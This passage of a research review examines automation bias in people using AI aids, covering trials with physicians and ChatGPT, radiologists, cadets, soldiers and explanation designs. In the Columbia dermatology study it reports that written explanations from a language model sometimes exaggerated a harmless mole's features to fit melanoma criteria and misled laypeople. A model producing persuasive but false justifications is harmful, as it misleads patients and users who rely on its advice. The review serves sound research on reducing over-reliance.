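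These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so they understate the effect of the errors. If the second group did as well as the first on those three cases, its average of 76.1% implies that its first-choice diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician, so the errors may have reduced accuracy even more among those who did.

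The trial cannot show whether AI-literacy training works, because everyone in it had taken the course.

| | Score with error-free advice | Score with planted errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points |
| Untrained physicians | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |

To measure the benefit of the course, a researcher would have to fill in the second row and compare the two losses. The course would have prevented more than half of the harm if untrained physicians lost 25 points, and none if they lost 11.6. Untrained physicians might even have lost less than that, because teaching doctors what language models can do and how to prompt them may encourage them to use the advice. Only the lessons on critical evaluation clearly discourage reliance on it. The trial does show that considerable harm remains after a 20-hour course, at least under these conditions.

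The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives its aim as measuring the extent and patterns of automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT, not the effect of the course. All 60 physicians in the trial described in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had been through AI training, as had all 72 in a later trial of on-screen cues, so those trials don't measure the effect of training either.

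The trial of planted errors also had no group working without ChatGPT. The physicians given flawed advice did worse than those given good advice, but they might have done no better unaided. Part of the gap could be due to good advice helping the other group.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another trial that did include such a comparison. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Qazi's physicians scored 84.9% with error-free advice, but their higher score may not be due to the course, because the two trials used different doctors, cases and versions of the model. The physicians with GPT-4 scored so far below the model alone that they must have left a lot of good advice unused, so a course should not aim only at making doctors more suspicious.

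Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection to the planted-error trial, arguing that wrong information from any source would have this effect. A doctor who received the same wrong diagnosis from a textbook or a senior colleague might well have made the same mistake, but the trial had no comparison group of such doctors. If they are right, the trial does not show that doctors give a computer's advice special weight, which is what many people mean by automation bias.

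The objection is sound, but the result still counts as over-reliance, because the physicians followed wrong advice that they could have checked with the conventional resources they had. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. If people defer to computers in particular, a course on the weaknesses of AI addresses the problem directly. If they defer to any plausible suggestion, they need practice in testing a suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, whatever its source. In the trust game described earlier, only the advice labelled as an AI's had a significant effect, which suggests that the source can matter, but deciding whether to cooperate with someone is very different from diagnosing a patient.

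The trial's high error rate makes it hard to say how much harm to expect in practice. The planted errors affected half of the recommendations, far more than a doctor would tolerate from a tool in regular use, but such frequent errors also give the doctor more chances to become suspicious. The Berlin results suggest that doctors may be less prepared for rarer errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that studies of harm from relying on AI are too few, or too limited in design, to establish how large or lasting the harm is.

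### Whether professional experience protects

Professional experience is a much longer form of training than any course, and the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) suggests that it helps people resist wrong advice. Very experienced readers gave only 2.6 percentage points more correct ratings than inexperienced ones when the simulated AI's suggestions were right, but 25.7 points more when the suggestions were wrong.

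This pattern makes sense if following good advice hides differences in skill. An inexperienced radiologist who copies a correct suggestion gets the same rating as an expert who worked out the answer. A hospital that judged its staff by their accuracy with a usually reliable aid could therefore fail to notice who could catch the aid's errors.

Even so, the very experienced readers were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues also could not randomly assign experience, and radiologists who stay in the profession and read many mammograms may differ from beginners in other ways. With only 27 readers divided by experience, a few individuals could change the size of the gap considerably.

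The readers were experienced with mammograms but had not yet seen this aid fail. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, so they began much like the Berlin students who had only seen their aid work. The Berlin results suggest that experts who had seen a few of the AI's errors beforehand would have done better. Dratsch and colleagues did not test this, and none of the failure-exposure experiments described here used experienced professionals.

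In aviation, by contrast, a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones. One possible explanation is that a long career makes people better at the task, which helps them recognise wrong advice, but can also give them thousands of hours with automation that worked, which makes checking seem less necessary. Radiologists judging an unfamiliar product would have had experience of the task but not of the automation, whereas airline pilots have plenty of both.

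If this explanation is right, years of service are a poor guide to who can safely use an aid without further safeguards. It would be more useful to know how well people perform the task unaided and whether they have recently seen this particular aid fail. Unaided skill deserves as much attention as warnings about bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. The Berlin students could benefit from seeing the aid fail partly because they had already spent hours learning to diagnose the faults themselves. A user who cannot do the task unaided may learn from a failure that the aid is fallible, but still cannot tell when it is wrong.

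## Comparisons between people who know more and less about AI

Another way to judge training is to compare people who already know different amounts about AI. These comparisons can cover thousands of people, including soldiers, whereas the Berlin laboratory tested a few dozen students at a time. But researchers don't control who knows more, so people who know more may also differ in other ways that affect how they use advice.

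### The aircraft task

The largest comparison comes from Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which appeared in a journal in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether each aircraft they saw belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The task had five steps:

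1. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. They identified five practice aircraft with no time limit and found out each time whether they were right.
3. They moved on to ten more aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. The first five were easier. In the last five, one of the three features could be completely hidden.
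4. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training.
5. They could then keep their answer or change it. In about one round in nine, no advice came and the first answer stood.

The advice was randomly right or wrong, so it was wrong about half of the time. The descriptions of the advisers gave no indication of this.

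Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI. The score combined knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (for example, having heard about AI in the news) and experience (programming and using AI applications). They then estimated how likely people were to change their answer after advice from the algorithm.

| Part of the score | Changed answer at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
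|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Reliance on AI therefore rises with a little knowledge of it, then falls or levels off with more. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too readily, and people who know a lot can tell when to question it.

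If they are right, a short introductory course could increase over-reliance by moving people from the bottom of the curve to the middle. Over-reliance rose most steeply with familiarity, which mostly measures exposure to the subject, and exposure may be all that such a course provides.

The overall rise is only five percentage points, though, and some people changed from a wrong answer to a right one. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who had done badly during practice, about 50% of changes were correct for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew a lot.

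The fall at the top of the curve is less certain than the rise. In their statistical model, a person's background score b shifts the log-odds of changing an answer by

1.289b − 1.547b²

This expression peaks at b = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part of the curve. The 16% estimate is for a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. At that score, the same formula gives about 19%, which is not clearly below the starting point of 20%. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22, so it is hard to say how much someone must know before more knowledge starts to reduce reliance.

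### West Point cadets and the public

Horowitz and other researchers later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They surveyed the cadets in 2025 and published the results in 2026. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI, with an average background score of 0.41, versus 0.25 for the comparison group.

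| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Identified practice aircraft correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| – when the adviser was extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| – when the adviser was still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow right AI advice (easier rounds) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The study's descriptive tables show higher rates of changing answers, 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets. Those tables count any change of answer and leave out the rounds without advice. Counting those rounds as "no change" would lower the rates only to about 20% and 12%, so the figures of 11.6% and 6.5% must also reflect a narrower definition of a change or a larger base. On either measure, the cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than the public.

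The percentages for following wrong advice also seem too low, because they appear to be calculated over every easier round with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right. In a separate model that covers only the rounds with wrong advice, the public followed it an estimated 18.2% of the time, still more than twice the cadets' 8.3%.

The last row of the table is much less informative because it probably includes people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, then 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with right advice, which is hard to explain unless those people were counted. If they were, the data don't safely support the researchers' conclusions that both groups rejected right advice equally often, and far more often than they followed wrong advice.

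The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still being tested, while the public barely distinguished between the two. The researchers regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on the better-tested adviser is sensible when the description is accurate, but in this experiment the two advisers were wrong equally often. The cadets' habit would not protect them from a supplier that exaggerated how well it had tested a product.

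### Whether training explains the difference

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presented the comparison as evidence that training works. West Point had made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 school year, and the article suggests that this and other efforts paid off. Horowitz was more cautious, telling Defense One that training "could be effective" and that the cadets were probably not representative of the military. The researchers did not investigate what caused the difference.

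West Point selects its students, and people who want a military career may take more care over identifying military aircraft. The cadets were also 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample, and the public sample came from nine countries. Unlike the randomized tests of training described earlier, this comparison cannot separate the effect of what the cadets learned from the effect of differences that already existed between the groups.

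The two surveys were also three years apart. The researchers reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's understanding of AI probably hadn't changed much. But they say that some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background must come from the greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. Students who have used chatbots for three years may have seen many AI errors outside their academy training.

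The cadets' skill at the task is a more serious problem. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half of the time, and the public sample identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, even with no time limit. Suppose two participants both believe that the algorithm is right 70% of the time and that its errors are unrelated to their own. If one is right 52% of the time, they should switch whenever they disagree with the algorithm, while one who is right 77% of the time should not, even if both have the same attitude to AI and the same knowledge of it. Horowitz and Kahn found this pattern within the general public, where people who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

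The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy in their model, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain it. But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill, because a single lucky guess raises the score by 20 percentage points. The adjustment probably accounted for only part of the difference in skill.

The same model also provides little evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets. After controlling for group, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This test looked only for a steady increase or decrease, so it could have missed a curve that rises and then falls. But the curve from the earlier survey doesn't predict the cadets' result either, because their average score of 0.41 is almost exactly at the curve's peak, where people should change their answers most. This comparison is approximate because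 the researchers weighted the parts of the score differently in the second study, but it makes AI knowledge an unlikely explanation for most of the gap.

The cadets' better results could still come from other training, such as general practice in making decisions under pressure. To find out, researchers could start some incoming cadets on a course earlier than others and test both groups in the same year. A cheaper but weaker test would compare first-year cadets with those about to graduate. The cadets in the study were aged 21 to 26, so probably few were beginners.

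### Soldiers who trusted the AI less

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the opposite problem in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets for military strikes. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

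*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives more detail about what appears to be the same research, conducted by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

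The University of Haifa project page *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains why either result was possible. Officers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because they worry about the AI's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes. The worry about who would answer for mistakes would be strongest when many civilians could die, which fits the results. The aircraft task had no such consequences, and the West Point cadets changed their answers about as often with AI advisers (6.5% of the time) as with human ones (6.1%).

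These findings don't show that the soldiers used the AI well. A lower approval rate for AI recommendations than for human ones shows which source people preferred, but not how many of the rejected recommendations were sound. Someone could approve fewer strikes on an AI's advice than on an officer's and still approve too many of both. The extra detail that removed the difference may have led people to approve more bad recommendations as well as good ones. The abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful, but approval rates alone cannot establish that.

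The experiments may also have given participants more time and attention than real operations allow. Shereshevsky raises a separate concern about the scale of AI targeting, comparing a human-led process that identifies 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. One officer reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. Under that workload, people who distrust an AI system in an experiment might still approve its recommendations quickly because they would lack the time to check them.

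Even so, the Israeli results are a problem for training that only teaches caution. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Before training, users accept 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The training makes them more suspicious of every recommendation, and both rates fall by ten percentage points.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | 72 | 63 |
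| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | 3 | 2 |

The course prevents one error of over-reliance and adds nine of under-reliance. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might well be true when the error is a strike that kills civilians, but it would not be true in most other work.

Rejecting the AI is also not always safer. If an officer relies instead on a less accurate human source, distrust of the AI could lead to more mistaken strikes. Governments that have committed to training military users of AI therefore need to know whether their personnel trust it too much or too little before they design a course. The results from the cadets and the Israeli soldiers suggest that this may differ between tasks, even among people with military training. A course for users who already distrust the AI would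 need to include cases where it was right and they were wrong, as well as cases where it failed.

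## Experiments that change how the user decides

Training has to suit what users already believe about an aid, which can be hard to find out. Changing the procedure seems to avoid this problem, because trusting and suspicious users have to follow the same steps. The simplest changes leave one person in charge of the decision but alter when that person sees the advice, what comes with it, or who will ask about the decision afterwards.

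### Judging before seeing the advice

People who judge a case before seeing the aid's assessment form their own view before the aid can influence them. In many public offices, the software shows its assessment first, and an official then clicks a button to confirm or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders in experiments that imitated RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend.

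In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain each read witness testimonies in three criminal cases. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the testimonies. Everyone answered twice, choosing high, medium or low each time. The judge-first group gave a verdict and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. The AI-first group confirmed or modified the rating and then gave a verdict with the rating hidden.

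| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judge first (74 people) | AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict with no rating on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Accepted the AI's rating | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The first row compares people who had not yet seen the wrong rating with people who had, so it shows the harm of wrong advice rather than the benefit of judging first. The second row is a fairer test of the procedure, and its difference is not statistically significant. Comparing each group's last answer gives a similar result (43.2% against 36.8%). In the judge-first group, the number of people with a correct answer fell from 49 to 32 after they saw the AI's rating.

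Few of them adopted the AI's answer outright. Because there were only three possible answers, the figures imply that 32 of the 74 people in the judge-first group ended on "medium", halfway to the AI's answer, as did 35 of the 76 in the other group. Counting only full agreement with wrong advice would miss this effect, even though a "medium" rating could still matter a great deal to a defendant whom every witness had cleared.

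The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers judge nine cases, three of which had wrong AI ratings. Agudo and colleagues also removed the ambiguous testimonies, so the right verdict was easier to see. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the rating put the probability of guilt at 18.1 out of 100 on average, against 28.2 among those who had. But the advantage again disappeared when people had to confirm or modify the rating. Of those who judged before seeing the rating, 31.3% got all three cases with wrong ratings right, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the rating first.

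Other experiments are more favourable to judging first. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen (2019), in which participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise theirs, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it.

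In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a Columbia-led group (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 623 laypeople to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. Each person judged 12 images with help from an AI that was right about four times in five, and was randomly assigned to see its suggestion before or after making their own decision. When the AI was wrong, both laypeople and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

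The study appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that the researchers had not expected to see the effect so clearly in experienced clinicians. The physicians deferred to the AI especially strongly when its suggestion came first and included a written explanation.

These results may disagree partly because the studies allowed different kinds of answers. The laypeople in the Columbia study had to choose between two diagnoses, so anyone who gave up a correct answer had to switch completely. Agudo's participants could move to "medium", and many did. If that is the reason, judging first would help most with yes-or-no decisions and least with ratings on a scale, where users can move partway toward the aid's answer without feeling that they have changed their minds.

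Having someone check an algorithm's output without first making their own judgement is a poor alternative. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), people monitoring an algorithm's predictions adjusted 64% of those with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest errors. Their adjustments to the worst predictions were also smaller (9.6 points on average, against 11.3 for the others). These differences are small, but useful monitors would have adjusted the worst predictions much more often and by much more.

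A user's first judgement might be more useful if it still counted after the user changed it. In Agudo's procedure, a correct verdict had no further effect once the participant had changed it. An organisation could instead keep the first judgement and send any case where it differed from the AI's to someone else. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee settles disagreements. They did not test this arrangement, and it would need more staff.

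### Forcing the user to think

Judging first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors already use others, such as checklists and a compulsory pause before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite studies in which such steps improved medical diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors of reasoning did. They wanted to know whether such steps would also help people advised by an AI.

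Their 199 participants, all adults in the United States whom they recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw its advice immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others worked with one of three forcing functions:

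- On demand. The advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- Judging first. The participant answered, saw the advice and could then revise the answer.
- Waiting. The advice appeared after 30 seconds.

| Finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
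| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but participants who received wrong advice under them still found the right ingredient only slightly more than half as often as people who had no AI. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, forcing functions raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong. Over-reliance on this task fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

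Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made some answers worse. The AI was wrong on three of the 12 questions that counted in each block. The published averages imply that participants found the right ingredient on about 72% of the other nine questions when the advice appeared immediately, and on about 67% when they faced a forcing function. These estimates are rough because the averages come from a statistical model. If they are roughly right, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by five on the questions where the AI was right, of which there were three times as many. That exchange makes sense for an organisation if following wrong advice does more harm than missing good advice, which is probably not the case for a company recommending recipes.

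The three forcing functions did not differ significantly. Each participant tried only two designs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The choice among them may therefore depend on practical matters. A 30-second wait would take up 50 minutes of the day for someone who handles 100 cases. Judging first also takes time, but it leaves a record of what the user thought before seeing the advice.

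Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, but neither difference was statistically significant. The pattern was clearer across all the designs: people coped best with wrong advice when using the ones they liked and trusted least. Staff allowed to choose their own software might therefore end up with the design that protected them least against wrong advice.

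Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who scored above and below the median on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, both halves became better at finding the ingredient under forcing (from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower). On the full task, only the upper half improved significantly, from 2% to 11%, while the lower half went from 3% to 6%. Although the upper half gained more, it liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice. The lower half showed no such difference.

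A compulsory step therefore doesn't affect everyone equally. It can make people stop, but how they use the pause depends on their motivation and on whether they can solve the problem themselves. Training might help with the latter. Buçinca and colleagues suggest requiring the step only when a model predicts that it will improve the decision. That would reduce annoyance and lost time, but the model could be wrong in the same cases as the aid.

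### Why explanations disappoint

Designers often add explanations of an AI's reasoning in the hope that users will spot faulty reasoning. Users don't have to read an explanation, so it demands less of them than a forcing function does and is not strictly a structural safeguard. The results are mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reviews the research and cites a JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) among those that cast doubt on explanations as a protection against over-reliance. It also cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

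The Columbia study shows how an explanation can worsen over-reliance while appearing to work. Laypeople in the study saw the AI's prediction in one of four forms. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed compared with deciding without the AI.

| What accompanied the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
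| A map of the image areas that influenced it | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| A written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each step down the table increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. The explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them better at telling when to follow it. Written explanations produced the highest overall accuracy because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images. On these figures, they would lead to higher accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would choose the written explanations, even though they caused the most over-reliance of the four options.

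Even poor explanations could persuade people. Dermatologists scored each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over the maps and similar images was more noticeable among explanations with low scores. When the AI was wrong, the language model sometimes exaggerated the features of a harmless mole to fit the criteria for melanoma, which a layperson is unlikely to notice.

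Physicians, by contrast, benefited most from the bare prediction, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient to the AI's errors. The difficulty of the task may explain part of this resilience. Without the AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. But difficulty cannot fully explain it, because 320 medical students attempted the same task, and Columbia DBMI reports that they deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did. Medical knowledge seems to let people test an explanation instead of just accepting it.

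Explanations can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers each assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, the workers decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and they could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. Those who received written explanations used the documents less, although they turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate. This comes close to the definition of automation bias, since the AI's explanation replaced the user's own search.

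The same experiment supports a simpler measure, putting the evidence next to the advice. Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which the sources were behind links to other websites, and people opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. Different tasks may explain some of the difference, but a document on the same screen clearly takes less effort to check. Time also affects how people use the evidence. In the first pilot sessions, which had no time limit, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers limited each claim to five minutes and changed the question to focus on the AI's verdict.

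Users' own opinions are a poor test of an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave explanations, but that is an improvement only when the system is right.

### A traffic light on each recommendation

A warning attached to a particular recommendation could be more useful than an explanation, because it shows the user which advice to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this idea in a randomized trial of 72 physicians, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). Each physician worked through six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three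 of the cases.

Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also received two cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard set of test questions, to give them a realistic idea of its general reliability. The other was specific to the case and consisted of an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green signal, which the researchers derived from the average of three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers. Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from negligible to very large.

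In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' performance by 11.6 points. The cues might therefore recover about two-thirds of such a loss, but this is only a rough estimate because the two trials used different doctors and versions of ChatGPT.

The trial measured what the cues added to training. According to its registry entry, every physician had completed at least ten hours of instruction on language models, including those who saw no cues. The trial shows that a further measure can still help physicians who have taken a course. It did not test whether the cues would work as well without the course, which a hospital would need to know before buying the software instead of training its staff. Untrained doctors might gain more because they have more to learn from a red light, or they might gain less because they don't know how to respond to it.

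The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two cues, because the same physicians received both. Measuring each cue's effect would require two more groups of physicians, one with only the benchmark figure and one with only the traffic light. The benchmark figure could even have worked against the traffic light if it made ChatGPT look more reliable than it was on these cases, where half of the recommendations contained errors. The wording of such figures also matters. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, 175 people classified images of tissue with help from an AI that was wrong 20% of the time. Those who read that it was 20% wrong followed its errors less than those who read that it was 80% correct, though Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song that found no such difference.

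The published abstract gives a single difference averaged over all six cases, and several patterns could produce it. If the cues made no difference to the three cases with sound advice, they must have raised scores on the three flawed ones by 15.2 points. If the cues instead made physicians distrust good advice and lowered scores on the sound cases by five points, the gain on the flawed ones would be 20.2 points. A green light may also have encouraged physicians to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored, in which case some of the gain came from reducing under-reliance. Qazi and colleagues wrote in their protocol that their main hypothesis concerned the flawed cases, so testing it requires the separate scores.

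A physician can ignore a traffic-light signal, so it is closer to a change in the aid's design than to a compulsory procedure. Unlike a training course, it can warn the physician about a particular recommendation. It also differs from a fixed prompt to verify everything, which users soon stop noticing. Jovchevski and colleagues call a red light a defeater.

The traffic light's usefulness depends on whether the other models make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so the three models giving the ratings were not especially likely to share them. Errors that ChatGPT makes on its own may be harder for other models to detect, especially if they were trained on similar text. If they missed such an error, the light would be green on a wrong recommendation, and the doctor would see four systems apparently agreeing. This kind of agreement increased over-reliance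 in *AI, Take the Wheel*. A trial using ChatGPT's natural errors would better show how the traffic light would perform in a hospital.

### Having to answer for the decision

Holding users accountable changes only what they expect to happen afterwards, not the advice or the order of the steps. The two classic experiments, both from the same circle of researchers, had differing results.

In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors with an automated aid. Two years earlier, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had found that holding professional pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made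 fewer errors.

A plausible explanation is that the students had little at stake until the experimenters made them accountable. Airline pilots already work under inspections, recorded flights and the threat of losing their licence, so an experimenter's extra demand adds little. Kupfer and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their reminder about legal responsibility failed. If this is right, formal accountability will help most where people currently answer to nobody for a particular decision, and a hospital or airline will gain little by reminding its professionals that they are responsible.

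The finding that pilots who felt accountable checked their instruments more does not establish that the feeling caused the checking. Mosier and colleagues noticed the link after the experiment and had not assigned the feeling at random. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so making other pilots feel accountable would not necessarily change their behaviour. Even if the feeling does cause the checking, the experiment does not show how to produce it, because the researchers' attempt to impose accountability did not improve performance.

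What people are accountable for probably matters too. The students were accountable for either accuracy or overall performance, and following a wrong directive hurts both. A manager who holds staff accountable mainly for how many cases they complete gives them a reason to check less.

Accountability also needs a reliable record of what the user did. The pilots in the 1998 study tended to remember signs of a problem that had not been there but would have fitted their decision. They could have sincerely and convincingly justified an action that the instruments did not support. A supervisor who wants to know whether someone checked the aid should therefore look at a log of the readings and documents they opened, rather than rely on asking them.

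## Experiments that add a second person, and a direct test against training

Airliners carry two pilots, and many other workplaces rely on a second person to catch what the first one misses. Most experiments on pairs who work with automation have tested shared monitoring, in which two people watch the same task and the same aid at the same time and give one response. Two people's errors are more independent when the second person judges without seeing the first person's answer.

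### The crew experiment

The most direct comparison of a second person with training comes from the 1998 report to NASA. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*, separate from their accountability paper of the same year. Psychologists had reasons to expect that a second person would either reduce errors or increase them. People often do simple, familiar tasks better in company. But Skitka also cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

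The 144 students used the same simulator as in Skitka's first experiment, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student was randomly chosen as the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, and also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

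Besides the same warning that the aid could fail, the students received one of three kinds of training:

- Normal training. They could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map.
- Must verify. They had to check every directive.
- Automation bias training. They learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. They also had to check every directive.

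Half of the crews, counting a student working alone as a crew of one, saw the word "Verify" with each directive. Each of the 12 combinations of crew size, training and prompt had eight crews.

| Training | Wrong directives followed (of 6) | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| Automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

A short explanation of automation bias cut commission errors by a third. Adding a co-pilot made no significant difference to commission errors, and neither did the prompt. None of these measures significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

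The evidence for training is weaker than it looks, however. Skitka reports an F-statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training. This statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and a value that high would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But her means and standard deviations, with 32 crews in each training group, give an F of only about 3.8. Chance alone would produce differences at least that large about 3% of the time. The numerator of F comes to about 12.6, so the report may give the numerator instead of F by mistake.

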